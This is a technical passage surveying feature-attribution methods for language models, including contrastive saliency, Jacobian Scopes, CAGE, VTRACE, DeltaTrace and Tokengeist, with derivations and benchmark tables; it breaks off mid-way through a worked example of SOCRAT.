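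Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanation to next-token prediction. In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary saliency maps usually attribute most of the prediction to the word just before it, here "from". That word matters because it rules out verb forms that don't end in "-ing", but a reader probably wasn't wondering why the model didn't write "bark". A contrastive map of why the model chose "barking" over "crying" highlights "dog", or "stop" if the alternative is "walking".

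The log-probability is closely related to these contrasts. Rearranging its gradient gives

∂log P_c/∂x_i = Σ_k P_k × ∂(S_c − S_k)/∂x_i

A feature's score for the log-probability is the average of its scores for the contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. Feature C in the earlier example scores −0.6 against the second token and 0.4 against the third, so its weighted average is 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.1. This average doesn't show that C counts against the first token relative to the second but in its favour relative to the third.

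Yin and Neubig adapted three methods: the gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure, which replaces a token's embedding with zeros. For the last two, a contrastive map is the target's map minus the foil's map. For the gradient norm, the gradients must be subtracted before taking the norm. If a word's gradients are (2, 1) for the target and (1, 2) for the foil, both have an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives (1, −1), which has a norm of 2 because the word affects the two tokens in different directions.

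To see whether the maps find sensible evidence, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, of which only one is grammatical. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, "themselves" is correct and "herself" is not, and "teenagers" is the word that decides it. They ranked the input tokens by score, took 1 divided by the rank of the first deciding word, and averaged this over sentences, so a map that always put the deciding word first would score 1:

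| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59, so several of the ordinary maps were no better than chance. The contrastive maps did better than the ordinary ones in every row, but most of the gains were small. For GPT-2, the improvement was consistent only where the model preferred the grammatical word. We should expect this if the maps are faithful, since a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the deciding word. The test compares maps with a linguist's idea of the evidence, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

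### The user study

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict what a model will write. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw an input to GPT-2 and two words, and guessed which word the model had preferred. There were 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "has" and "have" or "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2 had preferred the correct word in only half of the sentences, so students couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

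| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

After allowing for differences between students and between word pairs, the contrastive versions raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. They had a clearer effect on how often students found an explanation useful, raising it by 6.3 points. The task also suits contrastive maps, because it asks students to choose between two words.

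The averages hide a large difference between GPT-2's successes and its mistakes. When the model had scored the correct word higher, students guessed right in 74.5% to 79% of cases. When it had scored the wrong word higher, they guessed right in 47% to 52% of cases, no better than chance, whatever they were shown. None of these maps would have been much help in understanding the model's mistakes.

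### Choosing the foil

How useful a contrastive map is depends on its foil, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of possible foils, but many of them give similar maps. Yin and Neubig computed 800 million contrastive maps for GPT-2, using 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils with similar maps. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. With "black" as the target, other colours formed one group, and words for nationalities and regions formed another.

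Choosing a foil therefore largely means choosing a kind of distinction, such as gender or number, and one foil for each kind may be enough. When the user wants to explain a particular mistake, the foil is usually obvious. Ding and colleagues studied a translation that ended after "senate" without mentioning "house", so the natural contrast is between the end-of-sentence token and "house".

Contrasts can also show the influence of words the model has already written. When a translation network translated "your" as the polite French "votre", the ordinary map highlighted only words in the English sentence, which doesn't mark politeness. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms earlier in the translation.

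### Explaining the whole distribution

Sometimes there is no particular token to explain. When a model translates a difficult phrase, a dozen words may be almost equally likely, and its choice depends partly on chance. Liu and colleagues developed the Jacobian Scopes to cover such cases as well as single tokens.

A language model's last step turns a vector h, its final hidden state, into logits by computing z = Wh, where the matrix W has one row per token in the vocabulary. Let J_t be the Jacobian of h with respect to the embedding of input token t. The influence of that token is

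influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

for some direction v in the space of hidden states. It measures how far a small change to the token's embedding can move h in that direction. A single backward pass from the number v · h gives the influence of every input token, and the direction v determines what the map explains:

| Scope | Direction v | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the row of W for the target token | the target's logit |
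| Fisher | the direction that changes the probabilities most | the whole distribution |
| Temperature | the direction of h itself | how confident the model is |

Semantic Scope, the method that linked "liberal" to "Columbia", uses the norm of the logit's gradient as its score. It has the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret described, because adding the same vector to every row of W changes its scores without changing any probability. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope scores stay the same under this change.

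Temperature Scope uses the length of h. Doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles every logit. If the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the probability of the first token rises from 0.67 to 0.87. A longer h therefore means a more confident prediction. Liu and colleagues recommend this scope for number series, where a model may spread its probability in a bell shape over about 20 neighbouring numbers. A map for one number, such as "84", would leave out the rest of the curve.

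### Why a plain gradient can't measure a change in the distribution

The obvious way to explain a whole distribution would be to measure how much it changes when the input changes and take the gradient of that. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Before any change to the input, q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum. A smooth function has zero slope at a minimum, so the gradient is zero for every token, however much the model depends on that token.

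For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, raising one logit by δ gives a divergence of about δ²/8. A change of 0.1 produces 0.00125 and a change of 0.2 produces 0.005. Doubling the change quadruples the divergence, so the information is in the curvature rather than the slope. In general, if δ is a small change to the embedding of token t,

KL ≈ ½ × δᵀ J_tᵀ F J_t δ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

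F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities change when h moves in each direction. Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. F depends only on W and the probabilities, which are known after a forward pass, so computing it takes no second derivatives of the network.

F has principal directions u_i with strengths λ_i. The divergence, averaged over small random changes to a token's embedding, is proportional to Σ_i λ_i × ‖u_iᵀJ_t‖². Fisher Scope keeps only the strongest direction, so it needs one backward pass. When Liu and colleagues used 256 directions on LLaMA-3.2 1B, they needed 256 times as many backward passes and the results improved only marginally.

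### How well the scopes find influential tokens

Liu and colleagues compared the scopes with older methods on six small models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. One dataset, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a story passage, and the other for the last word of an English translation from German. For each of 1,000 passages per dataset, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Four of the twelve combinations, with larger falls indicating better maps, were:

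| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.20 |

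In each combination, they compared the best scope with the better of the two older methods. The scope was significantly better in 10 of 12. The difference was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation, and integrated gradients was clearly better for Gemma-3 4B on translation. The winning margins were modest, between 0.03 and 0.16. The comparison also slightly favors the scopes, because it picks the best of three scopes but the better of only two older methods from the same results.

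The exception depends on how the test removes tokens. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with padding instead of zeros, Temperature Scope did best for Gemma-3 4B on translation, with a fall of 0.48 compared with 0.43 for the better of the older methods.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that neither uses the word that the test measures. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Another possible explanation is that Semantic Scope and gradient times input explained the correct word's logit, while the test measured its log-probability. A token that raises all the logits together would rank high in their maps, although removing it might hardly change the test result. Adding gradients of the log-probability to the comparison would show how much of the advantage comes from considering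 the whole distribution.

### The Attribution Contract

The target score is only one of the choices behind a map of generated text. Nguyen proposes stating them all in an Attribution Contract, which has five elements whose initials spell SCOPE if "conditioning" stands for what is held fixed:

- The score is the number being explained, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever stays at its actual value and can't receive attribution.
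- The output is the part of the text being explained, such as one token or a whole answer.
- The process is how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- The eligible features are the parts of the input that can receive attribution.

Take a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". At least three contracts are possible:

| | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Span-level |
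|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of the whole translation |
| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | the whole translation |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Eligible features | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt only | prompt only |

The process is the same in all three. With integrated gradients, the local map concentrates on "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. The prompt-conditioned map concentrates on "black". Both can be correct, since the local map shows what helped to predict the next token and the prompt-conditioned map shows which part of the prompt mattered given the words already written.

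In these terms, the self-attribution fallacy is reading a local map as if it were prompt-conditioned. On OLMoE, Nguyen measured a share of 29% for the model's own earlier tokens and 25% for the question. Those shares come from a local contract, so they don't show that the question mattered less to the answer.

The generation process matters for models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine it over many rounds. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a user could ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", or which round determined that answer. For the second question, the eligible features are the rounds, and the method has to disturb one and measure how the probability of the final answer changes.

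Stating the contract also shows when two methods are not really competitors. The three Jacobian Scopes, for example, share every element except the score, so their maps explain different properties of the same prediction. Nguyen argues that a test should also follow the contract, changing only the eligible features and measuring the same score. The elements are easy to mix up. Nguyen's table of contracts lists the log-probability as the score for a single token, but most of the experiments use the logit.

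### Limits of the contract

The evidence that these choices matter comes from a narrow set of experiments. Nguyen used 120 of the 3,610 questions in a public dataset, with answers of at most 16 tokens, and tested only one attribution method, integrated gradients. The experiments on scores and eligible features used a single model. With plain gradients, the disagreement between probability and log-probability would disappear. Logits and log-probabilities can still rank features differently, since this follows from the derivations earlier in this section, which don't depend on the experiments.

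Nguyen acknowledges that the contract doesn't specify which question a user should ask. It also leaves out the attribution method and its baseline, so two people who agree on all five elements can still get different maps. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They asked language models multiple-choice questions and then had them explain their answers. They made one map of the prompt for the answer and another for the explanation, each with the log-probability of that full text as the target score, and compared the two rankings.

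For LLaMA-3.1 8B on one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the attribution maps for the model's answer and its explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. Slightly different builds of the model may account for some of the gap. But someone who used only LIME would have concluded that the answers and explanations drew on the prompt quite differently, when integrated gradients showed considerably more agreement.

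## Combining the scores of many generated tokens

A saliency map for one generated token is rarely enough, because someone who asks why a model gave an answer usually wants to know which parts of the prompt influenced a sentence or the whole response. A method therefore has to combine the scores of many generated tokens.

The raw material is a table with one map per generated token. Two open-source tools from 2023 produce such tables by running a classifier method at each step of generation. One is Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate sequences, and the other is the language-model interface of Captum. For the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", a table with invented numbers might look like this:

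| Score of | for "Le" | for "chien" | for "est" | for "noir" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "dog" | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| "is" | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "black" | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| "Le" | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| "chien" | | | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| "est" | | | | 1.1 | |

The first four rows contain the scores of the prompt, and the last three contain those of the words the model had already written.

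### Adding up the maps

The simplest way to get one map for the whole response is to add up the prompt's scores, as in the last column. For gradients, this sum has an exact meaning. The log-probability of a fixed response y1, ..., ym is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For any entry x_i of the prompt's embeddings,

∂log p(y | x)/∂x_i = Σ_t ∂log p(y_t | x, y1, ..., y(t−1))/∂x_i

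A single backward pass from the summed log-probability therefore gives the same prompt scores as adding the scores from m separate passes. Scores from gradient times input and occlusion also add in this way, as do those from integrated gradients if the response stays fixed along the path. Gradient norms don't, because the length of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their lengths.

The sum gives every generated token equal weight, so in a long response the introduction can outweigh the one number the user asked for. The sum also leaves out the last three rows of the table, which show how the French words depended on each other.

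This still leaves some influence that passes through the generated words. When the network processes "chien", it computes a hidden vector at that position, which depends on the prompt, and later positions use this vector. The gradient for "noir" therefore includes the prompt's effect through that vector. It misses only the effect the prompt had on "noir" by determining which earlier words the model wrote. In the toy model that writes "Good!" for a positive review, a summed map attributes "Good" to the review, but not the exclamation mark.

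### Tracing influence through a graph

Walker and Ewetz developed CAGE (context attribution via graph explanations) to recover this influence. It uses the whole table, including the scores of the generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated token by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1. If T_ij is the score of token j for generated token i, the share is

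A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(T_ik, 0)

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model generates y1 and then y2, with these shares:

| | from p1 | from p2 | from y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| y2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Judged by the direct shares, p1 and p2 mattered equally for y2. But y2 draws mostly on y1, which in turn draws mostly on p1. CAGE multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths:

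p1: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

p2: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

For longer responses, the matrix A holds all the shares, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens. Its square A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate token, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because a token can only draw on earlier tokens, so every path reaches the prompt after a limited number of steps. It also follows that the prompt's shares of any generated token add up to 1. To explain several tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows of the total.

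In the toy model, the exclamation mark depends entirely on "Good", and "Good" depends entirely on the review, so the review gets a score of 1. But the prompt as a whole would get 1 even if the model had barely used it, so these scores can't measure how much a response depended on the prompt.

The matrix calculation takes little computation once the table is filled. Filling the table takes more, so Walker and Ewetz keep it small by working with sentences. They average the token scores for each pair of sentences or, if the attribution method works by removing text, remove whole sentences.

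### How CAGE compared with summed scores

The researchers compared CAGE with plain summing on four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They filled the tables with five methods, including integrated gradients and the removal of single sentences. One test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted among the relevant ones. For each map of the final answer, they calculated the coverage, which is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method. These are two of the wins and all three losses:

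| Method and model | Summed scores | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences, Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Integrated gradients, Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Integrated gradients, Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Integrated gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention times integrated gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.399 |

The losses are tiny, and the average gain was 40%. But a map can do well on this measure just by spreading its scores evenly. In a problem with four relevant sentences and three irrelevant ones, a map that gave all seven the same score would assign each 1/7, or about 0.14. An equal share among the relevant four is 0.25, and anything from 0.125 to 0.375 counts as covered, so this uninformative map would get a perfect score. Mixing several rows of the table tends to even out the scores, which may explain part of CAGE's lead.

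Deletion tests avoid this problem. The researchers replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and tracked the probability of the original output. They measured the area under the deletion curve and MAS, a variant that also penalises scores out of proportion to their effect. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons over three datasets, but the margins varied a lot. With Qwen 3 8B and the sentence-removal method, CAGE reduced the area from 0.305 to 0.230 on multi-step questions. With the same model and a method based on the KL divergence, it reduced the area only from 0.185 to 0.184 on a task that involved repeating facts from the prompt.

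These results suggest that CAGE ranks prompt sentences better than summing does, but they don't directly confirm its account of how influence travels. The test scores the original text, so it can't detect how a prompt sentence affected the model's choice of words. A sentence that shaped the reasoning may still rank high in the test, because removing it makes the reasoning less probable or changes the hidden vectors that the answer depends on.

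### The assumptions behind the graph

CAGE assumes that influence flows linearly, so a sentence passes on its sources in the same proportions in which it drew on them. Suppose the model writes "Anna has 7 apples and Ben is 12", and 80% of the influence on that sentence comes from a prompt sentence about Anna and 20% from one about Ben. The model then concludes "Ben will be 13 next year". The conclusion uses only the part about Ben, but CAGE assigns 80% of the credit that passes through the model's first sentence to the prompt sentence about Anna. Smaller units would reduce this problem but make the table larger.

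Turning scores into shares also discards their size. If the raw scores for y1 are 0.004 and 0.001, because the model would have written that token after almost any prompt, the shares are still 0.8 and 0.2, and they count as much as if the prompt had been decisive. CAGE may also count some influence twice. If a method removes or alters the prompt to compute scores, the score of p1 for y2 already includes changes that pass through the hidden vector at y1, and CAGE then adds the path from p1 through y1 again.

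Discarding negative scores removes evidence too. If p2 made y1 less likely and y1 made y2 less likely, p2 indirectly favoured y2, but the graph has no path for this effect. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values would make the totals unstable, because signs flip and large values grow when scores are multiplied along a path. They cite guided backpropagation as a precedent, but discarding negative signals is part of what made that method's maps nearly identical for different classes.

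Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE without dividing the scores into shares, using 100 multi-step questions and Qwen 3 8B, and got mixed results. The deletion area, where lower is better, rose from 0.186 to 0.212 for sentence removal but fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, for attention times integrated gradients. The paper nevertheless describes the full version as consistently better. It presents the graph as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

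### Limited steps and all paths

Pan, Liu and colleagues introduced FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). It also traces influence through generated text, but stops after a limited number of steps. As *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, FlashTrace starts with a map for a whole span of output. The reasoning tokens that score highly in this map become the targets of the next step, weighted by their importance. Finally, the method combines the prompt scores from all steps.

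The number of steps matters when information passes through a long chain. Suppose y1 draws only on p2, y2 draws 0.9 on y1 and 0.1 on p1, and y3 draws 0.9 on y2 and 0.1 on p1. The scores for y3 depend on how many intermediate tokens a path may contain:

| Intermediate tokens allowed | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 |
| One | 0.19 | 0 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The method finds the most important source only after following the whole chain. CAGE's matrix formula covers every path, but a formula Walker and Ewetz give for a single token, taken literally, stops at one intermediate token.

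VTRACE, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, adds up all paths for models that answer questions about images. It gets its table from one forward pass. In each attention layer, a token's vector changes by a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. VTRACE scores each contribution by how far it points in the direction of the total change, keeps the positive scores and averages them over the layers. It then divides the whole table by its largest entry to get a matrix Ŵ and computes

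R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + ... = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

This is the same sum as in CAGE, written differently. The matrix also contains links between prompt tokens, and its scores don't add up to 1 for each generated token. A token's final score includes paths that merely pass through it, so the same path can add to the scores of several tokens. VTRACE's scores are therefore suitable for ranking tokens but not for dividing a total among them.

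In one of the paper's examples, the model's answer depended on a police officer's cap. The image patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. On average, the image received 0.7% of an answer's credit directly, 6.2% from paths of up to eight steps, and 8.5% from all paths.

Summing more paths almost inevitably moves credit to earlier tokens, so these percentages alone aren't evidence of faithfulness. The researchers therefore removed and restored image patches and question words in the order of their scores. Including longer paths improved the results for both kinds of token in both tests. When they dropped the indirect paths, the average deletion area for images and text together rose from 0.187 to 0.273.

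VTRACE also adjusts the balance between images and text, because other methods tend to rank question words and answer options above the relevant parts of the picture. It measures how far the log-probability of the response falls without the image (D_I), without the text (D_T) and without both (D_both). The image's contribution is its Shapley value in a game with two players:

φ_I = ½ × (D_I + D_both − D_T)

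If the falls are 30, 50 and 70, the image contributes 25 and the text 45. VTRACE then rescales the image scores to make up 25/70, or 36%, of the total. This doesn't change how the patches rank relative to each other.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods, including FlashTrace, on six sets of visual questions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had the best deletion and insertion areas on all six. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, its deletion area for images and text together was 0.178, compared with 0.241 for FlashTrace. There were a few exceptions with other models. With InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, FlashTrace was marginally better on one dataset, scoring 0.101 to VTRACE's 0.103.

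Explaining one span took a median of 0.24 seconds, and explaining all generated tokens took only slightly longer, 0.26 seconds, because both use the same table. With about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP 87 GB.

### Signed scores for a fixed response

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) again uses the summed log-probability of a fixed response. The method runs the model once on the original prompt and once with all the prompt tokens to be scored replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. The scores can be positive or negative and add up to exactly that difference, so the user can also sum them over a sentence or passage.

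Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace replaces slopes with ratios of changes, and it adds rules for the operations in language models. Suppose a token's logit is 0 in the reference run and 2 in the original run, while the logit of the only other candidate token stays at 0. The first token's log-probability rises by 0.57. The slope at the original input is 0.12, and multiplying it by the logit change of 2 gives a rise of only 0.24. DeltaTrace instead uses the ratio 0.57/2, or about 0.28, which reproduces the actual rise.

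Attention multiplies weights by values, and both can change between the runs. If a weight rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the value from 2 to 4, their product rises from 0.5 to 3. DeltaTrace credits each factor with its own change times the average of the other:

weight: (0.75 − 0.25) × 3 = 1.5

value: (4 − 2) × 0.5 = 1

These add up to the full change of 2.5. Treating the two factors equally is a choice, and as with AttnLRP, the result can depend on how a network groups a product of three factors.

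DeltaTrace and the summed gradient both keep the response fixed, so they capture the prompt's effect on the hidden vectors of the generated words but not its effect on which words the model generates.

Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the smallest deletion area on 10 of 13 tasks. The three it lost all asked the model to retrieve the values of several keys from a text full of distractions:

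| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieve eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieve the values of two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve the values of four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieve the values of eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 |

On the eight-key task, DeltaTrace still found more of the sentences that held the requested values. Its top 10% of tokens included 13.6% of this evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace thus matched the marked evidence better but was worse at finding the tokens on which the response's probability depended. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a form of recurrent memory, DeltaTrace had a smaller deletion area than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks.

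The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. The comparison also omits integrated gradients of the summed log-probability, which would also give signed scores with a fixed total. DeltaTrace would need much less computation, with only two forward runs and one backward pass, but the results don't show whether its scores are better than those from integrated gradients.

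### What the methods pass back and what they cost

These methods differ in how they treat the generated text and in how their cost grows with the length of the response:

| Method | What it traces through generated text | Signed scores | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient | Changes in hidden vectors | Yes | One backward pass |
| CAGE | Shares of influence along all paths | No | One map per generated token or sentence |
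| FlashTrace | Importance over a few steps | No | One attribution per step |
| VTRACE | Positive influence along all paths | No | One forward pass, plus three to balance image and text |
| DeltaTrace | Changes in hidden vectors | Yes | Two forward runs and one backward pass |

For the earlier example of a 200-token answer, CAGE with gradient times input needs 200 backward passes if it works with tokens, while DeltaTrace still needs one. These counts are only a rough guide to running time, because a single pass can take longer in one method than in another. In a timing test on 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total with a peak memory of 18.8 GB, and FlashTrace with one step took 12.2 seconds with a peak of 21.5 GB.

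VTRACE and DeltaTrace each did better than FlashTrace in most of their own tests, but those tests used different models and tasks. Neither paper compares its method with CAGE, so it is unclear which of the three ranks prompt tokens best.

### Conversations with many turns

A model acting as an agent may call tools, summarize the results and rely on that summary many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back through such a conversation. In its example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single map of this claim gives the highest score to the turn just before it, in which a tool confirmed the cancellation without mentioning insurance. The claim rested on an earlier turn, in which the assistant had decided that the customer was eligible based on their health reasons and a booking record.

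Tokengeist can use any attribution method that scores earlier text. It works as follows:

1. Score every sentence before the claim, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Select the three turns with the highest scores.
3. Stop at turns written by the user or the system. From a tool's result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
4. Repeat the procedure for each selected assistant turn, up to a depth of eight.

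The result is a graph of turns. The method removes any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link's score at the same turn. It uses the scores only to decide where to look next, whereas CAGE multiplies them along a path.

To test it, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. They compared each graph with a reference graph, using an F1 score for the links, which penalises both missing and superfluous ones, and the share of original sources found. These are results for customer-service conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B supplying the attention scores:

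| Scores from | Procedure | F1 for links | Sources found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Single map | 20.3 | 18.6% |
| Attention | Tokengeist | 52.5 | 89.1% |
| Text similarity | Single map | 10.3 | 39.8% |
| Text similarity | Tokengeist | 14.7 | 76.5% |

The fixed rule for tool results accounts for a third to a half of the improvement in the links. It adds at most 4 percentage points to the share of sources found, so the improvement in that share comes almost entirely from repeating the search.

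The benchmark measures agreement with a sensible account of where the information came from, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Text similarity scores don't use the model's internal workings at all, yet with repeated search they led to three quarters of the sources. Other language models produced the reference graphs. People reviewed a sample of 100 and settled some disagreements, but nobody drew a graph from scratch.

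The customer-service conversations came from GPT-4.1, whose attention weights are not public, so the maps show how another model processes the transcript. Tang and colleagues also regenerated the assistant's turns with Llama and used maps from Llama itself to explain them. In that test, the F1 score for links was 32.1 with a single map and 58.7 with Tokengeist. The test covers only 398 of the 3,099 claims in the main test, those whose whole chain of sources survived the regeneration.

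Each repetition needs another run of the attribution method. Tang and colleagues estimate at most kᵈ runs, where k is the number of turns selected each time and d is the depth. With their settings of k = 3 and d = 8, that is 6,561 runs. Real conversations should need far fewer, because Tokengeist expands each turn only once and the customer-service conversations average 27 turns.

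## Removing parts of the prompt when the output is text

LIME and Kernel SHAP don't need gradients, so the same approach can explain a language model behind an online service. But both methods fit numerical outputs, so the user has to get a number from the text for each shortened prompt. One way is to generate a new text and measure how similar it is to the original output. Another is to measure how likely the model is to produce the original output from the shortened prompt.

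### Generating again or re-scoring

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences from a museum's website. Sentence A is "The museum opens at ten", and sentence B is "Guided tours start when the doors open, at ten". A user asks when the museum opens, and the model answers "At ten".

One route removes a sentence, lets the model write a new answer and compares it with the original. The other keeps the original answer and measures how probable the model finds it after the shortened prompt, which is called re-scoring a fixed response. With invented numbers, the results might be:

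| Sentences kept | New answer | Same as the original? | Probability of "At ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | At ten | 1 | 0.95 |
| A only | At ten | 1 | 0.90 |
| B only | At ten | 1 | 0.80 |
| neither | It doesn't say | 0 | 0.05 |

The third column has the same values as the classifier with two redundant cues, so removing one sentence at a time gives both sentences zero. The probabilities are more informative because they show that the model became slightly less sure without A. Re-scoring also takes only one forward pass, whereas the model has to generate a new answer token by token. But re-scoring needs the model's probabilities, including those of tokens that have become very unlikely. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues point out in a 2024 preprint of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*.

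As with summed maps, re-scoring misses the prompt's effect on which words the model writes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a document that says someone was born in 1990. The model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If you re-score only the second sentence, the first still supplies the year, so the document may get no credit for the age. Generating again without the document would probably change both sentences.

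If the model generates the answer again and picks tokens at random, the new answer can differ by chance, even when the prompt is the same. The comparison also has to count "Ten o'clock" and "At ten" as the same answer. Re-scoring has the same problem, because the probability of "At ten" falls if "Ten o'clock" becomes more likely.

### SOCRAT

In 2017, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took the first approach with SOCRAT, the structured-output causal rationalizer. It needs only a system's input and output texts.

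The first step generates variations of the input sentence with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a random vector and then reconstructs the sentence from it. Training makes nearby vectors tend to produce similar sentences, so small changes to the vector give variations of the input. One variation of "Students said they looked forward to his class" was "Some students said they really went to his class". Larger changes sometimes produced nonsense, such as "What having they: visit to his language?"

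In the second step, the system processes every variation, and SOCRAT fits one logistic regression per token of the original output. For output token y_j, the regression predicts whether y_j still appears anywhere in the new output:

P(y_j appears) = σ(θ_1j z_1 + ... + θ_nj z_n), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Here z_i is 1 if the variation still contains input token i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient θ_ij measures the strength of the link between input token i and output token j. The regression is Bayesian, so it also estimates how uncertain each coefficient is. If the variations rarely drop an input token, its coefficients are very uncertain.

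The result is a graph that links every input token to every output token, which is hard to read for anything but a short sentence. The third step therefore splits the graph into groups in a way that cuts as little total weight as possible. Suppose a system translates "black dog" as "chien noir", with these link strengths:

| | "chien" | "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| "black" | 0.2 | 2.5 |

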